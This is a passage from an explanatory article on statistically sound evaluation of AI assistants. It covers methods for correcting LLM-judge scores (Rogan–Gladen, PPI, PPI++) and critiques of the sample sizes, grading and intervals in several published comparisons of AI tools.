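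Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated how far off a judge's score can be at a given agreement rate. A judge that is right on 82% of an assistant's answers can score that assistant up to 18 points too high or too low. The errors for two assistants can add up, so 82% agreement on each guarantees the right order only if their true rates differ by more than 36 points. If the assistants are two points apart, guaranteeing the right order requires 99% agreement. These are worst cases, but we can't rule them out from the agreement rate alone.

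A team can correct a judge's scores with a calibration sample, a set of answers that both people and the judge have graded. The team can use the sample to estimate the judge's error rates and solve for the true score, or to estimate the difference between the judge's average score and people's and subtract it.

### Solving for the true rate

If the team knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can run the earlier equation for the observed pass rate backwards:

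corrected rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For A this gives (0.7875 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.65 = 0.75, and for B (0.8275 + 0.40 − 1) / 0.35 = 0.65. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

The correction works here because it uses separate judge error rates for each assistant. Suppose the team instead pools all the human-graded answers and calculates one specificity for both assistants. A has 25 bad answers per 100 and B has 35, so the pooled specificity is (25 × 0.70 + 35 × 0.40) / 60 = 0.525. The formula then gives A 65.8% and B 74.2%, which increases B's false lead from 4 points to 8.4.

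Correcting both assistants' scores with the same error rates divides the judge's gap between them by Youden's J, here 0.475. This makes the gap bigger, even though the judge's leniency towards B created it. The correction would be right if the judge's errors had only shrunk a real gap.

Even with separate error rates, the corrected score can be very imprecise, because the team has to estimate those rates from a limited sample. Lee and colleagues derive a confidence interval that allows for this. Without their adjustments for small samples, the standard error is

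√(p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/b + t² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/g) / J

Here p is the judge's pass rate on n answers, t is the corrected rate, and b and g are the numbers of bad and good answers in the calibration sample. Dividing by J increases all three terms, and having the judge grade more answers reduces only the first.

Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 human labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. But the corrected score in that example is 0%, and the interval is narrow partly because it can't extend below zero. With the same judge (sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7) and an assistant that is right 75% of the time, the formula requires about 540 labels for an interval that narrow, split evenly between good and bad answers. People could get the same width without a judge by grading 290 random answers. The correction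 removes the judge's bias, but here it takes more human grading than using no judge.

To use fewer labels, Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten good and ten bad answers, then adding more of whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty. This is practical mainly for a team that already has graded answers, since nobody knows which new answers are bad until someone grades them.

### Subtracting the judge's average error

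Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no estimates of sensitivity or specificity. Suppose the judge grades both assistants on 1,000 questions, and a person grades both on a random 100 of them.

| | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, on the 900 questions without human grades | 79% | 83% | −4 points |
| Judge, on the 100 shared questions | 82% | 80% | +2 points |
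| Person, on the 100 shared questions | 77% | 63% | +14 points |

1. On the shared questions, the judge's figure for A's lead is 12 points lower than the person's (2 − 14 = −12).
2. On the other 900, the judge puts A four points behind.
3. Subtracting the judge's error gives −4 − (−12) = +8, so the estimate is that A leads by eight points.

If the 100 questions are a random sample, this estimate is right on average, even when the judge treats the two assistants differently. But it gives the judge's marks full weight, however noisy they are. A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight, λ:

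A's lead = person's figure + λ × (judge's figure on the other questions − judge's figure on the shared questions)

With λ = 1, this is ordinary PPI. With λ = 0, it ignores the judge and returns the person's 14 points. The most precise choice is

λ = share of questions without human grades × covariance of the two sets of paired differences / variance of the judge's paired differences

The two sets are the person's paired differences and the judge's. If the judge has the error rates in the opening example, errs independently on the two assistants, and the assistants' true marks differ on 30% of questions, λ is 0.9 × 0.139 / 0.282, or 0.44. The estimate is then 14 + 0.44 × (−4 − 2), or 11.4 points.

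By the judge's marks, the shared questions favoured A by six points more than the rest did. If the judge's paired differences tend to rise and fall with the person's, some of the person's 14-point lead probably came from the chance selection of questions that favoured A, and PPI++ subtracts that part. If the two sets of differences are unrelated, the judge's six-point difference contains no information about the person's result, and λ should be zero. The benefit therefore depends on how strongly the two are correlated. A judge that overrates B by a constant amount doesn't affect the estimate, because the constant cancels in the brackets.

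The gain is easiest to express as an equivalent number of human-graded questions:

effective questions = human-graded questions / (1 − r² × (1 − human-graded questions / all questions))

Here r is the correlation between the two sets of paired differences. In this example r² is 0.24, so the 100 human-graded questions are worth 127. These are the typical standard errors of A's lead:

| Method | Standard error |
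|---|---|
| Human grades alone, 100 questions | 5.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates for A and B | about 11 points |
| PPI | 5.7 points |
| PPI++ | 4.8 points |

Two of the three corrections are worse than ignoring the judge. The third, PPI++, helps, but only narrows the 95% interval from ±10.6 points to ±9.4.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples PPI always has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction. They also proved that, for right-or-wrong marks, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. The PPI methods also did better in their simulations with smaller samples.

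Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for a different reason. PPI can be biased if the calibration sample has a different mix of questions from the ones the judge grades, for instance if the labels are left over from last year. Rogan–Gladen stays valid as long as the judge's error rates depend only on whether an answer is good or bad, so a team could grade one sample and reuse it for every new version of its assistant. But if the rates also depend on which assistant wrote the answer, as in the opening example, the reused sample will give the wrong correction. A team that can grade a fresh random sample should use PPI++.

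If the judge gives graded scores instead of pass or fail, the team may be able to improve the correction by rescaling them. People may see little difference between answers the judge scores 4 and 5, but a large difference between those it scores 3 and 4. *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference* (van der Laan and van der Laan, 2026) shows that, in large samples, PPI++ is equivalent to fitting a straight line from the judge's scores to people's. A flexible curve that only has to keep rising can do better. For judges that choose between two answers, *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the judge's stated confidence for many groups at once, such as answers from the judge's own model family.

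### A confident answer in the wrong direction

Fiedler tested these corrections on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions whose answer key could replace human labels. The test compared two small models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B each served as judge. The judge saw the question and a model's reasoning, with the final answer letter removed, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. A random third of the questions formed the calibration sample.

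The shared Rogan–Gladen correction used human labels of Qwen's answers alone to correct both models' scores. This simulates the situation of a team that has already labelled its current assistant's answers and wants to test another without labelling more. One version of PPI++ used as many labels in total, split between the two models, and another used twice as many.

Biology had 717 questions. On the two thirds outside the calibration sample, Gemma 3 actually led by 4.8 points. The estimates of its lead follow, in points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

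| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, same number of labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |
| PPI++, twice the labels | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

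The judges' raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction made the false lead two to three times as large. Separate labels removed the false confidence but left intervals about 100 points wide. Only PPI++ clearly put the right model ahead, but it overestimated the lead by a factor of about three. Three of its four intervals missed the true value.

PPI++ probably overshot because the judges were so weak that it relied almost entirely on the labelled questions. There was only one split between calibration and test questions, and Gemma 3 may have done unusually well on the calibration third. Doubling the labels wouldn't have fixed this, because the extra labels came from the same third.

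Before trusting a corrected comparison, Fiedler proposes checking the judge's J for each assistant and the difference between the two Js. A low J makes any correction unstable, and a large difference means the assistants can't share a correction. Both problems were clear in biology. Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, and Gemma 4 31B had 0.18 and 0.53. Mistral Large rejected a quarter of Gemma 3's correct answers and almost none of Qwen's. Some of those rejections may have been fair, because the answer key covers only the final letter, while the judge had to assess the reasoning.

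The shared correction can be wrong even when the checks pass. In mathematics, Mistral Large's J values were 0.40 and 0.52, and the interval for their difference included zero. Gemma 3 was actually 0.3 points ahead, but the shared correction put it 8.9 points behind (interval −15.6 to −3.0). The PPI++ estimate was within about a point of the true difference.

A judge can also be seriously biased when J is the same for both assistants. For example, if its sensitivity is 0.7 and its specificity 0.9 on A, and 0.9 and 0.7 on B, J is 0.6 for both, yet the judge gives A 55% and B 69%. A team should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, as well as J.

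Conversely, a very inaccurate judge can get the gap between two assistants right by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large passed 72% of Gemma 3's answers and 70% of Qwen's, when the true rates were 33% and 31%. It overstated both rates by about the same amount, so its gap of 2.5 points almost matched the true gap of 2.6. The other judge put Gemma 3 four points behind Qwen on the same questions.

### How much human work a judge can save

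*The RAT* measures the benefit on retrieval-grounded assistants. It starts with 200 fully labelled questions from HotpotQA and adds 500 or 5,000 that only GPT-4o mini had judged. It estimates how often an assistant using Apertus 8B, a small open model, answered correctly, and how often it followed the desired policy of answering correctly when search had found all the needed documents and declining otherwise.

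| Questions that only the judge graded | Interval width, correct answers | Interval width, policy followed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 points | 9.4 points |
| 500 | 11.8 points | 8.4 points |
| 5,000 | 11.5 points | 8.0 points |

The average error of the estimates hardly changed. The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the 5,000 judge-graded questions narrowed the intervals about as much as labelling 35 more questions would have for the first measure and 75 more for the second.

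The judge passed 88% of correct answers but also 43% of incorrect ones, so it put the success rate at 57% when it was really 30%. Those error rates imply an r² of about 0.17 between the judge's marks and the human labels. With that value, the formula for effective questions predicts an interval of 11.4 points with 5,000 extra questions, close to the 11.5 found in the experiment. A team can therefore use a small pilot to estimate how much judge grades would narrow the interval before paying for thousands of them.

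The result may be too pessimistic for other judges, partly because GPT-4o mini dates from 2024. Also, an answer was labelled wrong unless it exactly matched one of the benchmark's reference answers, so the judge may have been right to pass some of the answers labelled wrong.

Even with a better judge, there is a limit to how much each human label can be worth. Dorner and colleagues proved that, for right-or-wrong marks, no method that is correct on average can make one human label worth more than 1/(1 − r²) labels, however many answers the judge grades. Their proof covers methods that use only the marks and a random sample of labels. PPI++ reaches this limit, so a cleverer correction won't help.

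They also proved that r² is at most one half when the judge is no more accurate than the assistant it grades. Each human label is then worth at most two labels collected without a judge. In their tests on exam questions and chatbot answers, a label was worth more than two only when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. In earlier applied studies they cite, it was rarely worth more than 1.5.

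The ceiling of two applies when judging is about as hard as answering. It rises to four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the assistant, and keeps rising as the judge improves. The higher ceiling matters for retrieval-grounded assistants because comparing an answer with a verified reference is much easier than finding the answer in a large collection. If references let the judge mark 95% of good answers and 95% of bad ones correctly for both A and B, r² for A's lead would be 0.71, and 100 human-graded questions would be worth up to about 350. Writing the references also takes human work, but the team can reuse them every time it changes an assistant.

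Adding judges is less promising. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found that a majority vote of five judges did no better than the best single judge in tests on human choices between chatbot answers.

### How many answers to label

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends human grades for at least 30 answers from each assistant, and never fewer than 15. These minimums are meant to keep the intervals and p-values valid, but they don't make the intervals narrow. With 30 human-graded questions, 970 more graded by the judge and the r² of 0.24 from the example, the interval for A's lead would be about plus or minus 17 points.

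The team can calculate how many human-graded questions it needs by multiplying the number it would need with human grades alone by 1 − r². This table assumes that the assistants get different marks on 30% of questions, that the team wants 80% power, and that the judge can grade an unlimited number of extra questions.

| r² between the paired differences | Human-graded questions for a 10-point lead | For a 5-point lead |
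|---|---|---|
| No judge | 230 | 930 |
| 0.2 | 180 | 750 |
| 0.4 | 140 | 560 |
| 0.6 | 90 | 370 |

The r² for single answers can be a poor guide to the r² for the lead. In the opening example, r² is 0.47 for A's answers, 0.20 for B's and 0.24 for the lead. The team should calculate the r² for the lead from the paired differences, using a pilot or an earlier comparison with a similar judge.

### Which answers to label

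The human-graded questions should be a random sample of all the questions. If the team picks interesting cases, or answers it suspects the judge misgraded, the correction will overstate the judge's errors.

For each chosen question, a person should grade the answer from every assistant. Grading only A's answers would not show whether the judge is lenient towards B. Grading A on some questions and B on others would show this, but would lose the benefit of pairing. With five assistants and 100 chosen questions, a person must therefore grade 500 answers, plus 100 more for each new version of an assistant.

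Even then, the check on the judge's error rates is imprecise. With the rates in the opening example and 100 human-graded questions, the difference between the two Js has an interval of about ±0.25. Narrowing it to ±0.10 would take about 640 questions. A team is better off using PPI++, which automatically allows for different error rates, than trying to prove that the rates are the same.

The labelled answers must also be separate from any that the team used to write or adjust the judge's prompt. Otherwise the judge will look more accurate on the calibration sample than it is on the rest, and the correction will be too small. Arawjo warns that even glancing at the disagreements and then tweaking the prompt counts as using those answers to adjust it.

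Judge scores need correcting even when the judge agrees closely with human graders. In one of Arawjo's simulations of pass-or-fail grading, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 produced a false finding about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%. On five-point scales, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. A judge with little random noise and a small, consistent bias toward one assistant will agree with people very well, but its consistency makes that assistant's false lead look significant.

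Perfect agreement on a small sample is also misleading, because PPI then calculates as if the judge never makes mistakes. Arawjo suggests adding two made-up answers per assistant, one that the judge wrongly passes and one that it wrongly fails, and disclosing this in the report.

### When one fallible person supplies the labels

All of these corrections treat the human grades as the truth. If those grades come from one person, PPI estimates the scores that person would have given if they had graded everything.

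Suppose a perfect judge is measured on A's answers against the careless grader from earlier, who marks 10% of good answers as bad and 10% of bad answers as good. The judge would appear to have a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of only 0.75. The correction would then change A's score from 75%, which was right, to 70%, the score the careless grader would have given. The grader who likes B's style would distort the comparison more. That grader scores A at 75% and B at 75.5%, so after correction the two will nearly tie and A's ten-point lead will be lost, however many answers the judge grades.

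*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to recover the judge's true error rates when the human grader's are known. The method requires the judge and the grader to make mistakes independently, which is doubtful when both accept the same fluent wrong answers. Estimating the grader's error rates also usually requires more grading by someone else.

A simpler approach is to improve the labels by dividing the questions among several people or having a second person regrade a random sample. Rechecking only the answers on which the first person and the judge disagree would take less work, but it would miss the mistakes they share. Every correction would bring the labels closer to the judge's marks and make the judge look more accurate than it is.

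### When to drop the judge's scores

Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using when r² is at least 0.4 but not when it is below 0.2. For pass-or-fail marks, these thresholds correspond to kappas of about 0.6 and 0.43. At an r² of 0.2, the judge adds at most 25% to the effective number of human-graded questions, which the team could match by grading a few dozen more.

The judge in the opening example is barely above the lower limit. On 1,000 questions, it saves the team from grading 27 by hand. At three minutes per answer, that is less than three hours of work, probably less time than it takes to write and test the judge's prompt.

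The team should also drop the judge's scores if it has fewer than 15 human-graded questions, or if J is close to zero for either assistant. It can then compare A and B on the human grades alone, using the ordinary paired methods, or improve the judge and test it again on new answers. The team should set these limits before it sees which assistant is ahead, so that the result can't influence whether it keeps the judge's scores.

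## Reading a published comparison

Readers can't regrade the answers in a published comparison, but they can often use its totals to calculate a confidence interval or find how many questions a claim is based on. The six comparisons below date from 2024 to 2026. Their scores apply to the products as tested, and vendors have since replaced several of those products.

### One grader and a wide gap

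In spring 2024, researchers at Stanford and Yale put 202 questions to three legal research tools for the paper *Hallucination-Free?* They wrote or adapted most of the questions and registered them publicly before testing, so they couldn't drop any that gave awkward results. One of three labelers marked each answer as accurate, incomplete or hallucinated. An answer counted as hallucinated if it made a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement.

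| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 175 words |

Lexis+ AI leads Westlaw by 23 points on accuracy. The totals don't show how the two sets of marks line up question by question, so we treat them as unpaired, which gives a 95% interval of plus or minus 9.5 points. Pairing them would probably narrow the interval.

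Grading errors are unlikely to explain the lead over Westlaw. A fourth labeler, with only the written criteria, re-marked 48 answers and agreed with the first mark on 41 (kappa 0.77). At that rate of disagreement, a second grader would change about 59 of the two tools' 404 marks, and roughly nine in ten of those changes would have to favour Westlaw to produce a tie.

In describing the grading, the researchers don't mention hiding the tools' names from the graders. They also tested Westlaw a month after the other tools, because Thomson Reuters had at first refused them access, so the graders' standards could have drifted in between. The researchers rechecked every hallucination label when they added Westlaw, which makes drift less of a worry.

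The difference in hallucination rates, 17% for Lexis+ AI and 33% for Westlaw, is also too large to be luck, but it is harder to interpret. Westlaw's answers were 60% longer, and a single false statement was enough to fail an answer. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's and made errors at its usual rate per word, it would have hallucinated on about 26% of questions, so length could account for about half of the difference. This matters to a developer deciding what to fix, though it may not matter to a lawyer who has to check every sentence anyway.

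Ask Practical Law AI appears to hallucinate as rarely as Lexis+ AI only because it left so many questions without a complete answer. Excluding incomplete answers, nearly half of its answers were hallucinated, compared with about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's. Ask Practical Law AI also searches a much smaller collection, written by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, so the test compares document collections as well as software.

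The 65% accuracy figure is a weaker finding than the lead because it depends on the mix of questions. Accuracy was highest on questions with a false premise, which made up 11% of the set, and lawyers may ask these more or less often. The study refutes the general claim that retrieval eliminates hallucination. It is less direct evidence against LexisNexis's narrower promise of "hallucination-free linked legal citations", since an answer could fail the study's test while linking to a real case.

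### A ranking from forty questions

Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* describes a test by the UK consumer group Which? in September 2025. The group asked six AI tools 40 common questions about money, law, health, consumer rights and travel. Its experts, including staff from its money and legal helplines, marked the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. Perplexity came first, ChatGPT second to last and Meta AI last. Laughlin doesn't say how many people marked each answer, or whether they knew which tool had written it.

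If the experts had marked answers right or wrong and two tools had differed on 30% of the 40 questions, the true gap would have to be about 22 percentage points for an 80% chance of a significant result. Scores that combine several ratings usually vary less. If the paired differences between two tools had a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, the detectable gap would be about 9 points for one pair chosen in advance, and 12 points after a Bonferroni correction for all 15 pairs. The top and bottom tools may well be that far apart, but neighbours in the ranking often won't be.

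The comparison of Google's two tools is less reliable. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, came up for only 28 of the 40 questions. Laughlin reports that they scored slightly higher overall than the Gemini chatbot, with better scores on law and health but worse ones on money and consumer rights. With the same standard deviation, the interval on 28 shared questions would be plus or minus 7 points. Each subject would have about seven shared questions, which would widen the interval to plus or minus 15 points. If the overall scores also include the 12 questions that only the chatbot answered, the two averages cover different questions, and Google may have withheld summaries for the harder ones.

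The individual mistakes are more reliable evidence than the ranking. One question was how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a tax-free savings account, when the real limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot gave investment advice without pointing out the error. This shows that they could make this mistake, but one recorded answer isn't enough to tell how often they would. Meta AI identified the error but finished last overall, so one memorable example is a poor basis for judging a tool.

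### Thousands of answers to thirty questions

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a much larger test with the BBC. Their report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), covers the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity available in May and June 2025. Twenty-two broadcasters asked all four assistants the same 30 questions, drawn from real audience searches. One broadcaster asked them in two languages, making 23 sets of answers. In total, 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them, and found a significant problem in 45%.

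One journalist seems to have graded each answer, since the methodology refers to "the original evaluator" and gives no figure for agreement between graders. Project teams then checked every "significant" rating. That check would catch marks that were too harsh more reliably than marks that were too lenient, because nobody systematically reviewed the answers that had passed.

If the 2,709 grades were independent, the interval around the 45% rate would be plus or minus 2 points. But the rate ranged from 26% to 67% across the 23 sets, which suggests a between-set standard deviation of about 11 points. It also varied a lot by question: leaving out sourcing problems, it was 9% for how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and 48% for whether Trump was starting a trade war. A rough allowance for both kinds of clustering widens the interval to plus or minus 5 or 6 points.

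The problem clearly occurs in every language tested, since even the best set had a rate of 26%. But the results are not a reliable basis for ranking the languages, because each set came from a different group of graders, and some groups may have been stricter than others. The EBU and BBC themselves warn against using the results that way.

Differences between broadcasters matter less when comparing assistants, since every broadcaster graded all four. These percentages come from the published totals and counts:

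| | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem | Significant factual error | No factual error at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 54% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 47% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 53% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 48% |

The overall gap between Gemini and its rivals is far too large for clustering to explain, but it comes almost entirely from Gemini's poor sourcing. Gemini had the lowest rate of significant factual errors, though it was third best when minor errors were also counted. The data don't support reading the headline result as evidence that Gemini got the news wrong twice as often as its rivals.

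The prompt given to each assistant may have made the sourcing problem worse. It included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and Gemini often named a broadcaster as its source without linking to anything. People who ask about the news without that instruction might see fewer such cases.

The order of the other three assistants is less certain. Perplexity leads Copilot by 7 points, plus or minus 5 if the grades are independent. Clustering would only have to widen that interval by 40% for it to reach zero.

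The EBU and BBC also report that the BBC's own rate of significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37% in this one. The rounds had 362 and 237 answers, so the drop is 14 points, plus or minus 8. Easier questions may explain some of it. Questions for the second round had to be set further in advance, so they probably covered fewer fast-moving stories, which assistants are known to handle badly. The drop in significant accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%, is small enough to be due to chance.

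People still cite the figures even though the products tested are no longer current. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) cited the 45% figure in July 2026, 13 months after the broadcasters collected the answers.

### Eighteen questions counted three times

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* compares services from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai, and its authors work for CustomGPT.ai. They gave each service the same 1,000 documents and asked it 1,000 factual questions, each three times. Three LLM judges from different model families compared the answers with reference answers, without seeing the services' names. The judges were unanimous on 98.9% of the grades. The paper reports no check against human graders, but grading against references is comparatively easy.

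In the most striking result, Gemini answered 98% of the questions whose answers weren't in the documents, compared with 22% for OpenAI's service and 17% for CustomGPT.ai's. There were only 18 such questions, each asked in three runs, but the published intervals use the Wilson formula with a sample size of 54, as if all 54 questions were different.

| | CustomGPT.ai | OpenAI | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
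| Answered when it should have declined | 9 of 54 | 12 of 54 | 53 of 54 |
| Published interval | 9% to 29% | 13% to 35% | 90% to 100% |
| Interval with 18 questions | 6% to 39% | 9% to 45% | 79% to 100% |

The second set of intervals is more accurate because the repeat runs added very little information. The number of wrongly answered questions never changed by more than one between runs.

The main contrast still holds when each question is counted once. OpenAI's service declined 14 questions that Gemini answered, and the reverse never happened. The exact test gives a p-value of about 0.0001. The difference between CustomGPT.ai and OpenAI is three questions against four, so the paper is right not to rank them.

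The prompts differed too. Those for Google's and OpenAI's services included an instruction to decline when the documents lacked an answer. CustomGPT.ai's didn't, because of a platform limit discovered afterwards. This makes Gemini's result look worse, since Gemini answered despite being told not to. The prompt may also partly explain OpenAI's low rate.

These 18 questions have a large effect on the overall ranking. The paper gives 1 point for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, and it counts any answer to the 18 as wrong, even a true one. Averaged over all questions, OpenAI scores 0.86, Gemini 0.79 and CustomGPT.ai 0.77. If true answers to the 18 had earned credit, Gemini would have scored 0.85, clearly ahead of CustomGPT.ai at 0.78.

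Unanswerable questions made up 1.8% of the set, but only by accident, because the web pages collected for those questions turned out not to contain the answers. Based on the published counts, CustomGPT.ai would overtake Gemini if that share rose above about 2.6%. Half of the Warsaw students' questions had no source page, so a buyer with users like them should expect a different ranking. The buyer should also decide whether a true answer from the model's memory deserves the same penalty as a false one.

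The paper's figures for accuracy on attempted questions, from 97.0% to 98.0%, need similar caution because their intervals also count repeated runs as separate questions. The percentages cover different questions too, since CustomGPT.ai declined 11% of the questions while Gemini declined almost none, and a service that skips hard questions should do better on the rest.

The paper computes confidence intervals for the overall score by resampling whole questions, which is the right way to handle repeated runs of the same question. OpenAI's lead over CustomGPT.ai is statistically significant by this method. OpenAI also stays first whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point or 9. Every answer and judge's vote is public, so anyone who distrusts a vendor's study can redo the analysis.

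### When a judge and three people see different improvements

*Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested JAMN Bot, an assistant that explains a Canadian university's rules for postponing exams and has only ten passages in its knowledge base. Three people graded its answers to 43 questions for groundedness and correctness on a scale from 0 to 2, and GPT-5.4 graded the same answers with the same rubric.

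| | People's average | GPT-5.4's average | Kappa, GPT-5.4 and people | Average kappa between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | 1.63 | 1.67 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Correctness | 1.24 | 1.44 | 0.14 | 0.60 |

GPT-5.4's grades matched the human graders' much less often than theirs matched each other, so it couldn't replace one of them. Its average for groundedness was still close to theirs, but it graded correctness more leniently, by 0.20 on average. It gave the same correctness grade as the human median on only 18 of the 43 answers. If most of its other grades were off by one point, the margin of error on that 0.20 is roughly plus or minus 0.2. GPT-5.4 was probably more lenient, but 43 questions are barely enough to establish that.

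Agreement can differ this much between measures in other studies too. In *ragR* (Rehman, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a judge generally matched two human annotators but did less well at identifying unsupported statements. A single agreement figure across all measures would hide this weakness.

The version of JAMN Bot that students would use runs on a compressed model, whose numbers are stored at lower precision to save memory. Farinas and colleagues also tested the full-precision model through an outside provider. Human graders gave it 1.43 for correctness, 0.19 higher than they gave the compressed model. GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, gave it an average of 1.48 over three runs, only about 0.04 higher than it gave the compressed model. Farinas and colleagues conclude that a language-model judge understates the loss from compression.

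That conclusion goes further than the data. People preferred the full-precision version on 20 questions and the compressed one on 8, which gives a p-value of 0.036 on a sign test (it compares wins and losses as the exact McNemar test does). That is decent evidence of an improvement, though it would not be significant after correcting for the test of groundedness as well. But the difference between the improvement measured by people and that measured by the judge is 0.15, with an interval of roughly plus or minus 0.3, which includes zero. The paper also acknowledges that the two versions used different providers and different code, so compression may not be the cause.

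People graded the two versions in separate rounds, so drift in their standards could explain some of the improvement. Their agreement on groundedness did fall between rounds, from a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.89 to 0.66. Mixing the two versions' answers and hiding which was which would have removed this doubt without adding any grading work.

GPT-5.4 also ranked seven models, including itself, on the same questions. It came first at 1.83 out of 2, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model came last at 1.17. Two judges from other companies also put GPT-5.4 first, so self-preference probably doesn't explain its position.

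Farinas and colleagues treat differences below 0.08 as noise, because one model's average moved by about that much when they varied the temperature. That threshold doesn't account for chance variation in which questions were chosen. If two models' paired differences had a standard deviation of 0.5, the interval on the gap between their averages would be plus or minus 0.15. The results would still support the last-place ranking, but not the paper's claim that the large DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B, because that gap is only 0.13. DeepSeek's scores were also unusually unstable, with a standard deviation of 0.115 across three runs.

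### Forty sentences that weren't a random sample

*Beyond Similarity* (Sun, Xu and Li, 2026) compares ways to choose which parts of Wikipedia's neutrality policy to put in a language model's prompt. The model rewrote 107 Wikipedia sentences that editors had flagged as biased. Sun and colleagues' method, TAG, selects only the rules that apply to the sentence. They compared it with supplying all the rules and with ordinary retrieval, which finds passages on a similar subject. An LLM judge decided whether each rewrite had fixed the problem.

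Two students also graded the first 40 sentences, without knowing which method had produced which rewrite. Their kappa was 0.68.

| Share of the 40 sentences fixed | TAG | All rules | Ordinary retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| According to people | 92.4% | 85.0% | 65.0% |
| According to the judge | 70.0% | 55.0% | 47.5% |

The order is the same in both rows. Sun and colleagues present this as support for the ranking, but the support is modest because two random rankings of three methods match one time in six. The absolute scores differ, with the judge's lower by 22 points on TAG, 30 on all rules and 17.5 on ordinary retrieval. The judge's 70% is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of sentences that a reader would consider fixed, and because the gaps vary, adding the same amount to all three scores wouldn't correct them.

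Only one gap in the human grades is reported as significant, TAG's lead of 27.5 points over ordinary retrieval. The published p-value of 0.003 fits a split of 12 sentences to 1. TAG's lead over all rules is about three sentences in 40 and could easily be chance. (Two people grading 40 sentences can't produce 92.4%. The nearest possible figure is 92.5%, which also matches the published gap, so this is probably a slip.)

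A bigger problem appears when we subtract the 40 sentences from the full set. On all 107, with DeepSeek-V4 writing the answers, the judge passed 73 of TAG's rewrites, 68 with all rules and 65 with ordinary retrieval. If the human check used the same rewrites, the remaining 67 sentences look like this:

| Rewrites the judge passed | TAG | All rules | Ordinary retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 40 sentences | 28 | 22 | 19 |
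| Other 67 sentences | 45 | 46 | 46 |
| All 107 | 73 | 68 | 65 |

TAG's whole advantage comes from the sentences people checked. The paper doesn't name the model behind those rewrites. If it was Qwen3, the other model in the study, TAG would still trail all rules, 41 to 45, on the remaining sentences. Sun and colleagues disclose that the 40 checked sentences weren't a random sample, but they compare only the methods' ranking with the full results, and the ranking doesn't show how much the gaps shrink.

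The human check therefore shows only that TAG beat ordinary retrieval on the first 40 sentences, not that it is better on sentences of this kind in general. On the full set, TAG leads by 7.5 points, and if the methods differ on 30% of sentences, the interval around that lead is plus or minus 10 points. Grading 40 sentences drawn at random from the 107 would have taken the same effort and given a much more useful answer.

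### What to look for in a report

Most of these problems were visible only because the reports included enough counts to recompute their results. A reader can do the same with the items below.

| What a report should state | What the reader can check |
|---|---|
| Where the questions came from, and how many different ones there were | Whether they resemble the reader's own, and whether repeats or translations inflate the sample |
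| The number of questions behind each separate claim | Whether a headline rests on 18 questions out of 1,000 |
| Product versions, test dates and exact prompts | Whether the result still applies, and whether every assistant had the same instructions |
| The grading rule, including how it treats refusals and long answers | Whether another reasonable rule would change the order |
| How many people graded each answer, how they divided the work, and whether they knew which assistant wrote it | Whether strictness, drift or favouritism could explain the gap |
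| Agreement on a random sample, for each measure and each assistant | Whether an LLM judge or a single grader treats the assistants alike |
| Wins, losses and ties for each pair of assistants, or all the marks | The paired interval |
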